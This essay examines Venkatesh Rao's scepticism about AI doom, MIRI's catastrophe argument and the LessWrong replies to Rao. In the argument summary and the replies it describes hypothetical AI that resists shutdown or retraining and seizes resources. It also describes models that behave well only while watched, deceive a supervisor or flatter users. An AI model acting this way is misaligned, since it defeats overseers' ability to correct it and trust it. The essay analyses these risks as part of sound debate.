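# Venkatesh Rao on AI, AI doom and the rationalist safety community

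## Who Rao is and how he stands to the rationalist community

Venkatesh Rao is an essayist and independent consultant who has written online about technology, organisations and culture since 2007. For about as long, he has closely followed the rationalist community, a group of bloggers who came to fear that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity, and he has regularly made fun of the idea. He thinks fears specific to AI are nonsensical because they rest on confused concepts. Many people who hold those fears read him anyway, and some are his friends.

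### The blog, the newsletters and the threads

In his *2023 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup*, Rao introduces himself as a former engineer and researcher who left salaried work in 2011 and has since consulted, mostly for technology companies. His main outlet was the blog Ribbonfarm, which he started in 2007. Its early posts were mostly about work, management and business books. In 2011 he began publishing guest posts and meeting readers in person. A loose scene grew up around the site, with an annual gathering called Refactor Camp that last met in 2019. In *Ribbonfarm Resurrected* (2026), Rao counts 60 contributors over 17 years. He wrote 875 of the roughly 1,100 posts, and his regular co-writer Sarah Perry wrote 45.

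The essays that made Rao's name have little to do with AI. The *For New Readers* page on his blog, Ribbonfarm, starts with "The Gervais Principle", a theory of office politics drawn from the television comedy *The Office*, and includes "The Internet of Beefs", on online feuding. Rao closed the blog on 13 November 2024, his fiftieth birthday. In 2026 he rebuilt it as a static archive with a chatbot that answers from his old writings.

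Rao also writes a newsletter, which was called Breaking Smart from 2015 to 2019 and mainly covered technology. He wrote in *Upcoming Changes* that its scope had outgrown the name, and from 2019 to 2024 he called it Ribbonfarm Studio. Since October 2024 it has been a weekly called Contraptions, where he publishes his recent essays on AI.

Rao posted more than 150,000 tweets as @vgr between 2007 and 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter and Rao stopped posting regularly. In February 2026 he announced in *vgr: The Twitter Years* a free online book of 101 threads and 396 single tweets. The threads include some of his bluntest statements on AI. In the book's *Preface* he recalls working briefly with the investor Marc Andreessen in 2014 and 2015, and says people probably associated him most with Twitter's Silicon Valley start-up crowd. He does not oppose AI; he programs and writes with it, and used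 it to build the Twitter book.

### The people he argues with, and their terms

Asterisk's *rat traps* traces the rationalist community to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor to the blog, split off a forum called LessWrong for practicing "applied rationality". Within a few years the forum's leading writers, including Scott Alexander and Katja Grace, had their own blogs. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades on the dangers of advanced AI.

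Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that preventing human extinction is one of the most important ways to do that. Rao now lumps both movements with the AI safety field and parts of the AI industry under the name "EA formation".

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and superintelligence is a system that substantially surpasses humans at all of it, including science and war. Even Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares avoid the term "AGI" in their 2025 book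 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because people disagree so much about what it means. Rao goes further and holds that the concept itself is not well posed.

### The standard argument for catastrophe

That book and MIRI's *The Problem*, an online statement from the same year, give the strongest current version of the argument, which has five steps.

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge a machine by plugging in more chips. A system that can do AI research can also speed up its own improvement. So AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence.

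2. A superintelligence would pursue goals. Finishing a long task in a surprising world means getting round one obstacle after another, and MIRI means no more than this persistence when it speaks of goals. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, without any feelings about winning. Companies want the same tenacity in their products because it is useful.

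3. Those goals would not be the ones the developers had in mind. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read from the numbers what the system will do somewhere new. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and so produced people with a sweet tooth. Those people went on to invent sucralose, which, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) points out, satisfies the taste and provides no energy.

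4. Nearly any such goal, pursued hard enough, collides with human survival. More resources and more control help with almost every aim, while a shutdown or a retraining gets in the way of it. The argument needs no malice. People who clear forest for farmland mostly have nothing against orangutans.

5. Humans would lose, and would get no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Safety methods that worked on systems too weak to take over may fail on the first one that can, and engineers could not learn from that failure in the ordinary way.

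MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon and forcefully, and they want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Many people who worry about AI give much lower figures. MIRI quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once gave a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and at another time said the risk was above half.

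Some of the steps also have more support than others. Kraus (2025) reviews the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds that it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would beat humanity, and what will happen in the years before one exists. He objects, for instance, that evolution had no engineer to pause it and run tests, and that less capable AI might help to align its successors. Rao's disagreement starts with the vocabulary that both sides of this argument about probabilities accept.

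### Neighbours, guests and "friends with footnotes"

Rao (2026) writes in *EA Safety* that Ribbonfarm and Overcoming Bias started at about the same time and that their readerships overlapped from the beginning. Rationalists also wrote for Ribbonfarm. Jacob Falkovich, whom the podcast Clearer Thinking introduces as a rationalist who writes the blog Putanumonit, published "Winning Is for Losers" there in August 2017. He followed it with a serial, "Predictable Identities", which had reached its 27th part by April 2020.

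David Manheim's contribution came closer to the subject of AI. His *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016) discusses the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant 2018) classifies the ways that optimizing too hard for a metric goes wrong. Scott Garrabrant listed a MIRI address on the paper. The topic is an ongoing concern in alignment research, since a trained AI optimizes very hard for a metric. Rao was therefore publishing people who worked on the alignment problem, though he denied that it existed.

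Ribbonfarm still published some sceptical writing about rationality. In its *Full Archive (1,117 posts)*, 167 posts have the tag "Rationality Critique", though the number is rough because an AI model did the tagging during the 2026 rebuild.

In September 2014 Scott Alexander published *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map* on his blog Slate Star Codex, a fantasy map of the rationalist internet that showed blogs as towns. Rao says his blog, Ribbonfarm, was in a corner with the tag "postrationalist". Commenters seemed unsure what the word meant. One asked what on earth the postrationality movement was, and another had looked through the "About" pages of the sites on the map and still had "literally no idea". The label stuck, and Rao says the postrationalist neighbourhood became known as a place for people who had "outgrown" rationalism or were curious about things beyond it.

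The term "postrationalist" describes a drift of readers better than a doctrine, and Rao never claimed it for himself. He credits Sarah Perry with starting what became postrationalist Twitter, says he deliberately stayed on its margins, and calls himself "a sort of distant uncle" to a later offshoot. *List of Blogs*, which comes from within the rationalist community, puts his blog Ribbonfarm under "Rationalist Adjacent", along with the economics blog Marginal Revolution. That milder label is probably more accurate than "postrationalist".

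Rao calls his friends in the community "friends with footnotes". He likes them and thinks their integrity equals or exceeds his own, but he disagrees with their foundational ideas and feels no duty to defend those ideas or to argue about them, even in private. He has mostly left the disagreement unspoken. In public it came out as what he calls "mild, friendly mutual trolling and snarking", and he says he generally chose to say less in public when discussing an idea could affect a friendship.

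Rao says his differences with the rationalists went "largely unlitigated" for nearly twenty years. Leaving differences alone helps keep friends, but it does little to settle them. He suspects that the rationalists, if they notice him at all, see him as a sometimes annoying clown, "mostly harmless and ignorable", and he says he used to feel much the same about them. By September 2026 he had changed his mind because he thought they had become too big and consequential to ignore.

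### How literally to take him

Rao exaggerates on purpose and says so. In his farewell post, *Ribbonfarm is Retiring* (2024), he calls himself a "careless shitposter" and says his stray theories do best in public because of Cunningham's Law, the saying that the easiest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. On the Contraptions "About" page, he says his larger schemes rest on "questionable assumptions" and "flimsy evidence", but defends them as often having been entertaining food for thought.

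In a June 2021 thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) writes: "There is no AI alignment problem." Later in the thread he allows for alignment "in a more practical sense", meaning biased systems and systems whose workings nobody can explain. He calls the ethics of such systems important but sees it as ordinary risk management. He is denying that there is a problem of steering a superintelligence, though the first sentence quoted alone would make him seem to deny that AI can misbehave. He also compares his periodic declarations of scepticism to reminding religious relatives that he is not religious, which suggests that each one will contain little new argument.

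The essays since 2025 also raise the question of who wrote the sentences. From early 2025 Rao experimented heavily with AI-assisted writing. He labelled those essays, usually shared his prompts, and put them in a separate section of the newsletter called Sloptraptions, which readers could choose to receive. On 5 September 2026 he dropped the labels. Readers should now assume that AI had some part in everything in Contraptions, from the first idea to the prose. He usually uses the current version of ChatGPT and leaves most of its verbal habits alone. He writes that he is "fine sounding like an index-fund voice" if he has something interesting to say.

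Rao does not accept that writing with AI weakens his responsibility for the text, or that honesty requires him to disclose it. He jokes that he stands behind all his work "shiftily, inconsistently, and unreliably", however he produced it, and he offers no other assurance. He also reports that AI tones down his quirks and "significantly amplifies" his appetite for grand theories, so it may have made some claims in his later essays more sweeping.

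Much of Rao's writing about the safety community came after the change in policy. He published "The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing" on 13 September 2026 and "EA Safety" four days later, so the phrase "friends with footnotes" comes from an essay under the new policy. It is reasonable to hold him to the positions in these essays but risky to rely on their exact wording. The old threads are his own prose, and essays that ran in the main newsletter before the change, outside Sloptraptions, should be too. Rao (2026) says he used AI only as a programming collaborator on the Twitter book and wrote the preface and chapter summaries himself.

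## The argument that special fears of AI are ill-posed

In a June 2021 thread, Rao wrote that there is no AI alignment problem. His main reason was that he does not think AGI is a coherent idea. He calls it a motte-and-bailey, in which someone asserts a grand claim but defends a more modest one when challenged. The modest claims here are that particular programs keep getting better at particular tasks. The grand claim is that all this progress converges on a machine that can think about anything. Rao compares the grand claim to believing that better and better aeroplanes will converge on a time machine.

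Rao puts most of the blame on the word "general", which has an exact meaning in computer science. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, is fully general because it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Rao thinks people extend this result to intelligence, where nobody has a comparable definition of everything there is to do. He doesn't think humans are general intelligences either.

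This argument works against anyone who means "general" in an absolute sense, but many people who worry about AI mean something weaker. In a reply to Rao called *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'*, the LessWrong user ukc10014 used the AI researcher Richard Ngo's definition of AGI. An AGI in Ngo's sense uses skills such as reasoning, memory and planning to match or beat humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks, for instance running a company or formulating a scientific theory. A machine could meet that definition without being able to do everything, and people could reasonably worry about it whether or not "general" was the right word for it.

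### Ordinary fears and special ones

Rao made the full argument a year later, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. The essay is undated, but Rao's *Sitemap* for 2022 lists it after *August 2022 Core Dump*, which was posted on 6 August. A LessWrong user called PointlessOne shared it on 21 August in a link post of the same title (2022), about three months before ChatGPT came out. Rao had in mind the models GPT-3, which continued text, and DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from descriptions.

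Rao starts with the fears he shares. Drones may kill more efficiently than guns, an AI may misread an X-ray, a bad software update may disable a whole fleet of Teslas, and trading algorithms may lose billions. He also includes most complaints about social media algorithms. He considers these hard problems that engineers can handle with the usual risk management methods. He puts nuclear weapons ending the world in the same category, so a risk he calls "normal" can still be enormous.

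The special fears are those that apply to AI but no other technology. Rao thinks they come from hyperanthropomorphic projection, which means attributing to AI "super" versions of traits that we see in ourselves and understand badly. The five traits he lists are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He calls them pseudo-traits because he thinks the words are too confused to support an argument, even though sentences containing them are easy to read, as "water is triangular" is.

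He doesn't deny that something real lies behind the words. He compares them to "dark matter", a label for something that physicists can detect but don't understand. He also allows that a few philosophers, such as Ned Block on consciousness and Michael Bratman on intention, use some of the terms carefully. He objects to using the words as a guide to action. A sailor with an old map marked "here be dragons" might pack spears and spells. The spears could help against sharks, but only by luck, and the spells would do nothing.

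### The premises

Rao replaces the pseudo-traits with a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat. Nagel meant what it is like for the bat, not what it would be like for a person to hang upside down in a cave. Rao shortens "something it is like to be" to SIILTBness, which an entity has if it has a coherent experience of its own.

1. People with special fears of AI attribute super versions of human traits to it.
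2. Those traits mean something only when they belong to an entity with SIILTBness.
3. SIILTBness needs worldlike experience, meaning experience with enough structure to be divided into a self and a world outside it.
4. Data scraped from the internet does not provide worldlike experience.
5. So there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, and talk of a superintelligent GPT-3 describes nothing.

He illustrates the conclusion with Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue. A colour isn't the kind of thing that can be intelligent, so it can't be superintelligent either.

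Premise 3 rests on an account of how a child develops a self. An infant's sensations are confused at first, but they come from a real world and have a lot of structure. Things within reach of the hands and mouth are fully three-dimensional. Further off, objects shift in predictable ways as the child moves, and the sky is practically flat. The child can use these regularities to work out where its body ends, then to tell its own perceptions from the things it perceives, and eventually to recognise other minds. Rao says this account is based on his own experience, a sample of one.

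He thinks the internet has no such structure. It is a "random junk-heap" of recordings and text by people the model has not yet learned to recognise as people. A model might pick up a sense of time from the order in which the data arrives, but it would have no sense of distance, no body and no physics. At best its experience would be like a dream. He concedes that such a system could be dangerous in the way a psychotic person with a brick is, but he wouldn't call it "super" anything.

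The argument depends most on premise 2, which Rao defends least. He introduces SIILTBness as what all the pseudo-trait words are meant to refer to, so the premise is nearly true by definition. That seems fair for sentience and consciousness, which describe experience, but much less obviously so for intelligence and intention, which people also use to describe what something does. MIRI's account of goals, for instance, requires only persistence.

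### The salamander and the bus timetable

Rao doesn't believe that computation alone could produce experience, a position philosophers call Strong AI, but he grants it to be as generous as he can to the other side. He then tests it on a salamander, which he picks more or less arbitrarily as the simplest animal with SIILTBness.

Suppose someone replaces the neurons in a living salamander's brain one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, producing a robot salamander, A. Someone also builds a second robot, B, with the same kind of silicon brain, all at once. The two behave in much the same way. Perhaps the procedure slowly killed the salamander, and A and B are both "zombies", the philosophical term for beings that act conscious but experience nothing. Perhaps A has experience and B does not, either because the salamander's experience survived or because a new one somehow appeared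 during the replacement. Perhaps both have experience. Rao finds none of these answers satisfying. He can't think of a reason why experience must disappear during the replacement, or why it couldn't, so he accepts that a computer might have SIILTBness.

Rao also concludes from the example that SIILTBness has little to do with intelligence, since salamanders aren't very clever, and that making GPT-3 bigger wouldn't supply it. But the example is also a problem for premise 2. Robot B would hunt the same insects and run from the same birds whether or not it felt anything. If a zombie salamander is even possible, a creature's behaviour doesn't settle whether it has experience, and other people have to deal with its behaviour either way. Rao would need a reason why this stops being true for cleverer machines, and he doesn't give one.

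Rao uses the bus timetable to answer a different argument. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play Go better than any human, and people took this as evidence for superintelligence because it could look further ahead in the game than a person can. Rao replies that a printed bus schedule "arguably thinks 1000 moves ahead", and that if you can't memorise it, it must be "smarter" than you. He means that a higher score on one narrow measure doesn't establish a general trait. He adds that Go is a closed world, in which the board is all there is and a player can't have a mistaken map of it.

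One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the timetable can't adjust to events. If roadworks close a street next Monday, the timetable will be wrong and will stay wrong, whereas a Go program changes its plan after every move by its opponent. Rao is right that looking many moves ahead is a poor measure of intelligence, but the example leaves out the ability to adjust a plan, which MIRI's argument depends on. The commenter's objection, however, doesn't show that skill at Go extends to anything else.

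### What would make the fear coherent

Rao describes an AI that people could coherently fear. It would be situated, meaning it has a particular location and a boundary between itself and everything else. It would also be embodied, which for him means it is made of matter it tries to protect or enlarge. A robot could be both. Developers would have to train it on a lot of structured sensory data until it had something like a self, then increase its abilities and wait to see whether it turned hostile or indifferent to people. At that point, Rao says, there might be an alignment problem distinct from ordinary engineering, though he thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

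Rao doesn't think a body is strictly necessary for subjective experience. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, because it learned by playing against itself, which gave it a small, impoverished world.

### Whether danger needs experience

Many LessWrong replies objected that the essay was about the wrong thing. One reader gave up early because it seemed to be about consciousness, which has very little to do with the fears people on the site describe. ukc10014 made the same objection in detail by examining two arguments from 2022 that never mention experience.

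The first is by Ajeya Cotra, who imagined a company training one large neural network on many kinds of task, from writing software to forecasting, and rewarding whatever its human judges scored highly. Such training would favour long-range planning, unexpected solutions and a good model of what the judges like. The resulting system might behave helpfully only while the judges could catch it misbehaving. The second argument, by Ngo, is similar. In it, a network first learns to aim at outcomes that go along with reward, then learns enough about its own situation to pursue them while still scoring well in training, and finally becomes too capable for people to supervise.

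The evidence for this at the time was thin. ukc10014 mentions a system that tried to deceive its human supervisor in a toy environment, and cases where GPT-3 tailored its answer to the person asking instead of giving the true one. ukc10014 admits that the later stages were speculation. Still, both arguments are about what training rewards, so anyone who rejects them has to show that training won't have these effects, whether or not the system has an inner life.

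So premise 1 is true of only some people. Rao says he is writing about informal discussion, which he puts at about 90 per cent of the popular conversation about AI, and ukc10014 agrees that his may be a fair criticism of mass-media writing. But Rao quotes nobody who holds the view he attacks, and because he draws a conclusion about special fears in general, he needed to answer the careful versions of those fears too.

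### Byrnes's question and Rao's answer

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, said he had only skimmed the essay but was willing to grant its whole argument about bodies. If a powerful AI does need a robot body, he wrote, people can build robots and eventually will. The body could even be simulated, so that making more copies would take only more computers. He asked Rao which of three things he believed: that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Byrnes rejects all three. He expects machines to eventually run something like the algorithms in John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster, in billions of copies.

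Another reader posted the question under the essay, and Rao answered it there. He still thought that building such an AI would take many very unlikely steps, though he conceded that "forever" is a long time. Mostly he argued that the machine couldn't do what Byrnes feared. He said an AI with full SIILTBness would call for normal risk management, more like "aligning" with sharks or with the virus that causes Covid-19. He also argued that a hundred times more computation would not make it a hundred times more effective, because the hard part is dealing with the world. "Computation is a powerful force, but reality is more powerful," he wrote. He suspected that the benefits of more thinking level off and that humans are already close to the limit, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

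This argument differs from the one in the essay. If effectiveness levels off as computation grows, then it makes sense to ask how effective an agent is and to compare a machine with a person. Rao has moved from calling the fear meaningless to calling it false. This position is better because people can test it, but he offers little evidence for it. Brains had to evolve to run on food and fit through a birth canal, and those constraints don't apply to a data centre. The comparison with a virus also counts against premise 2, because there is presumably nothing it is like to be a coronavirus, yet it killed millions of people.

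Another commenter replied that even if individual thinking levels off, copies might not. The commenter argued that one person can't take over a government mainly because it takes many people and someone gets arrested, and that perfect copies of one AI would have less trouble cooperating. As a lower bound, the commenter described a milder disaster in which AI hackers encrypt the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao said that normal risk management could cover this too, by extending the lessons of reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. He was scornful about self-replication, saying that people imagine computers spreading through the universe like bacteria in a petri dish.

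How much they disagree depends on what "normal" covers. If it covers nuclear war, calling AI a normal risk isn't reassuring. ukc10014 emphasizes the differences between Rao's examples. Bridges fail one at a time, thermostats are simple, and none of these things tries to deceive its owner. Trading algorithms are the closest match to AI, because the firms that run them are opaque and interconnected, and their staff have reasons to game whatever the firm measures. Ordinary engineering also depends on learning from accidents. Safety researchers treat AI as a special case mainly because they worry that it would allow no second try, and Rao's answers don't address that worry.

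Rao didn't want to continue the debate. He compared arguing across this divide to a debate between creationists and evolutionists, and said he had written the essay to mark the limits of his interest in the subject.

### Text-trained models since 2022

Much of the essay holds up reasonably well as a description of GPT-3, which answered prompts and did nothing between them. ukc10014 wondered at the time whether a later model, told that a worker had died, could order flowers for the family, which would mean finding the address, choosing a suitable website and paying with its owner's card. AI agents now do errands like this. They learned most of what they know from text, and they make plans and change them when something goes wrong. By 31 August 2026, Rao was discussing an AI incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*.

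Models have also produced new mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who as a doctoral student had proved a famous conjecture about such sets, said the solution was from "The Book", the imaginary volume in which Paul Erdős said God keeps the most beautiful proofs. Such a proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained on text can have at best a dreamlike grasp of anything.

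Rao can respond to these results in two ways, and each means giving up a premise. He can say that the new models have some SIILTBness. Then premise 4 is wrong, or at least out of date, because developers no longer rely on scraped data alone. They also set a model tasks such as repairing a program, run the result and reinforce what worked, so the model has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, and Rao was willing to make an exception for it. Or he can say that there is still nothing it is like to be one of these models, which may well be true. In that case planning and problem-solving don't need SIILTBness, and premise 2 fails for the traits that could make an AI dangerous.

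Premise 3 could still be true either way, since nobody has shown how to tell whether a machine has experience. But a claim only about experience no longer gives much reassurance about what machines might do.

Rao could reply with the thermostat example. He accepts that a thermostat has a sort of intention to keep a room at 68°F, and that setting it is a form of alignment. He objects when people use the same word for a thermostat and a godlike mind, as if they had shown that one leads to the other. Today's agents are somewhere in between, and their existence doesn't prove that the scale extends to a godlike mind. His warning about the timetable still applies. One LessWrong commenter asked why an AI could beat every human at chess but not at politics or war. The Erdős proof doesn't settle that question, because mathematics, like Go, is a closed world where a computer can check each step.

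## AI as accumulated experience and as ordinary technology

Rao has also proposed several other ways to picture AI. The most developed is in "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", published on 11 May 2021, about a month before the thread in which he denied that there is an alignment problem. He suggests measuring AI in time instead of intelligence. On this view, a capable AI stores far more experience than anyone could gather in one life, and people can draw on it.

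### Artificial Time

Rao starts from a 2009 paper by Google researchers, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". He takes it to show that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less, at least under certain conditions. Cheap storage made the data available. He borrows George Dyson's definition that big data begins when storing data costs less than deciding what to do with it. Machine learning supplied the simple algorithms. Rao guesses that one line of code in a modern image-recognition system does the work of 100 or 1,000 lines in an old one.

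He reasons that if so little code can do so much, the intelligence must have moved from the code into the data. Training compresses an enormous amount of data into a compact model that can make decisions in new situations.

Thousands of self-driving cars send their raw driving records to the same system, which can learn from all of them. People can't pool their experience like this. "You can't think with two-human-lives worth of data," Rao writes. Someone who reads his essay gets his conclusions, filtered through his limits as a thinker and writer, but not the experience behind them.

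Training a model takes the most powerful computers available, but a phone can often run the finished product. A person can therefore use centuries of accumulated experience without owning the machines that gathered it. Rao calls this "Artificial Time" and thinks of it as a prosthesis for the mind. He calls the much denser history in which computers operate and learn "superhistory."

His main example is Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand at chess in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, but he had grown up playing against computers, and Rao suggests that in terms of experience he may have been 200 years old. Commentators noticed that Carlsen pushed on in positions where human tradition suggested giving up. Players call a team of a person and a program a "centaur". Rao calls Carlsen a "latent centaur" because he had no program to help him during the match but had already learned from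 programs.

The example doesn't fit the theory very well. The chess programs of Carlsen's youth mostly searched through possible moves and scored positions by rules that programmers had written and tuned. They hadn't learned from centuries of play. They show that a person can learn from a machine, but the machine's skill came largely from the clever code that Rao says data has replaced. AlphaGo Zero is a much better example of his theory.

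### How old is a language model?

Rao admits that, for effect, he made up both Carlsen's age and the suggestion that a good writing assistant would let Rao write like a 1,046-year-old instead of a 46-year-old. He thinks someone could work out a proper way to calculate such ages. One obvious option is to use reading time. If a model were trained on ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, its training text would contain 7.5 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 30 billion minutes, or about 57,000 years, to read it all.

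OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which works out at only 1,700 years of nonstop reading. That would make GPT-3 younger than the pyramids, although Rao calls the pyramids "mere babies" by comparison.

But reading time measures only volume, and Rao cares about how much of the material is new. He imagines a town with a stable population of 10,000 over a century. Together its people live a million years, but their lives are so alike that he estimates only around 230 years of new experience, or about two hours per person per year. The same ratio would reduce the 57,000 years of reading to 13. That is surely too low for a library, since books vary more than days in a small town, but Rao doesn't say what the right ratio would be.

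His other totals are inconsistent. He says the average person in history has added perhaps five minutes to the shared stock, and that all of human history comes to tens of thousands of years. But roughly 100 billion people have lived, and five minutes from each would make nearly a million years. "Artificial Time" is a suggestive metaphor, but nobody could use it to measure anything yet.

Rao's account of AI as accumulated experience has a larger gap as an answer to fears of superintelligence. He tells the reader that "you're living as an agent being augmented by supertime", so the person stays in charge and the machine supplies the experience. That was a fair description in 2021, but today's AI agents draw on the same store of experience with little supervision. If 57,000 years of reading can make a person formidable, it can presumably do the same for an AI agent.

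Rao also expects AI's "growing non-humanness" to overwhelm the human biases in its training data, which he thinks is good news. Hiring, for example, could become a game like Go, which an AI would practise until it picked surprising and excellent candidates. Someone worried about alignment would ask why human decency should survive a process that removes human prejudice. The hiring example also conflicts with his later argument that Go is a closed world and that success there is little evidence of success in the open one.

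This essay is also in some tension with his attack on hyperanthropomorphic projection the following year. In 2021 he calls language models "Ancient Ones" because they have read so much, but in 2022 he calls the internet a junk-heap that can't give a model worldlike experience. The two essays are consistent if "experience" means usable information in the first and something felt in the second. However, reading them this way means conceding his LessWrong critics' point that capability doesn't depend on feeling.

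### Ooze and cameras

The superhistory essay belongs to a series called Mediocre Computing, whose name is a dig at talk of godlike machines. Flux's interview with Rao, *why mediocrity seems to be the key*, introduces his view of AI as an "emergent, messy, and deeply human technology" shaped by mediocrity.

In *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, another essay in the series, Rao connects superhistory to his "Fear of Oozification" (2023). He takes up the writer Matt Webb's description of AI as intelligence "too cheap to meter" and says that oozification results when intelligence gets that cheap. Rao thinks AI literally has the infinite capacity for taking pains that people used to call genius. Its advantage here comes less from its long memory than from its ability to spend long hours working through a problem in much finer detail than any person would bother with.

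"A Camera, Not an Engine", also from 2023, is about what people find inside a trained model. Rao described his June 2026 sequel as further thoughts on "photography in latent space, now with agents!" A latent space is a model's internal map of its data, on which similar things usually lie close together. Someone who prompts a model brings out a pattern already in it, much as a photographer chooses where to point the camera but doesn't usually make what is in front of it. The comparison suits a program that draws pictures on request, but it suits agents less well because an agent that edits a file or spends money changes the scene as well as recording it.

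### Humans as mitochondria

By autumn 2026 Rao was making larger comparisons. In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) suggests that human culture is going through a reorganisation similar to the one that produced complex cells about two billion years ago. Before then, all life consisted of simple cells like bacteria. One such cell formed a permanent partnership with a bacterium that was unusually good at producing energy, and the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria. During the same long transition, the cell's genes became enclosed in a nucleus. Forests, octopuses and people all descend from these new cells. In Rao's comparison, humans are the mitochondria and AI is the nucleus.

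He offers the comparison because he thinks people argue about whether AI will be good or bad before they have worked out what it is. They picture a brain in a box, like HAL 9000 or Skynet, an image he points out is older than the internet. Actual language models were trained on a huge amount of material that people had put online, including books, jokes, tutorials, fan fiction and arguments. He concludes that AI was "gestated inside" human society and still depends on it, rather than arriving from outside like an alien.

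Rao is right that the models came from human culture, and the old picture of AI leaves this out. But that origin doesn't determine what a system will do, just as growing up in a family doesn't guarantee that a child will get along with them. MIRI's worry about unintended goals applies whatever the source of the training data.

The comparison between humanity and mitochondria isn't very comforting either. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they lost most of their genes or passed them to the nucleus. Those in human cells have 37 left and can't survive alone. If humanity went the same way, it would live on but no longer control its own future, which many people in AI safety would count as an existential catastrophe. Rao says the prospect is "not obviously either" good or bad and presents the metaphor as coming before any moral judgement. He also suspects that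 some future in which humans aren't central is unavoidable, though he doesn't argue for that.

### AI panic as mercantilism

In *Cognitive Mercantilism*, published on 25 October, Rao (2026) turns from biology to economic history. The piece drew far more likes than anything else he wrote that autumn. While reading Joyce Appleby's *The Relentless Revolution*, a history of capitalism, he noticed that fears about AI resemble four beliefs people held about wealth before capitalism.

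| What mercantilists believed about wealth | What Rao thinks people now believe about intelligence |
|---|---|
| There is a fixed amount, so one country's gain is another's loss | It sits in human brains and their products, so companies and countries should hoard it |
| The poor are unruly, and elites must govern them for their own good | Less intelligent people will misuse AI, so cognitive elites must control it |
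| Supply is what counts, and ordinary people hardly matter as buyers | Controlling the supply of talent and AI is what counts, and ordinary people hardly matter as users |
| Most people are good for nothing but farm work | Most people can do only low-grade mental work, so automation would leave them useless |

Rao emphasizes the fourth belief most. Perhaps 80 per cent of people once farmed. Better farming methods reduced that share to a tiny minority in rich countries, and the rest found other things to do. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, yet he eats better than an early modern peasant could have imagined. He thinks most people could likewise consume a lot of intelligence without producing much of it.

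Appleby's history also suggests that the new activity might come from people wanting new things. Britons began to want tea, sugar, tobacco and coloured Indian cottons. Their working year grew from about 250 days to 300 before there were factories, and much of the increase was voluntary.

This is a good reply to the assumption that there is a fixed amount of useful thinking to do. But the Britons in this story could pay for their tea because employers still wanted their labour. Farm machinery replaced people on farms and left them free to work in mills and offices. If AI can also do the jobs that replace the old ones, wanting more things won't give people a way to pay for them. A good outcome would then depend on who owns the machines and how governments share the proceeds.

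The comparison also doesn't fit people who fear catastrophe, because they don't think intelligence is scarce. They expect developers to make more and more of it, and that abundance worries them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI with earlier inventions, but they mainly argue that AI will take decades to change the economy. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations, which takes time. Rao is more interested in what kind of thing AI is, and in 2021 he warned that anyone who expected traditional organisations to merely "adopt" it was in for a shock.

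### When AI speeds up its own development

Both historical comparisons are weak in the same way, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. Farming improved over centuries because people kept inventing better tools and methods, and the tools did not help design their replacements.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

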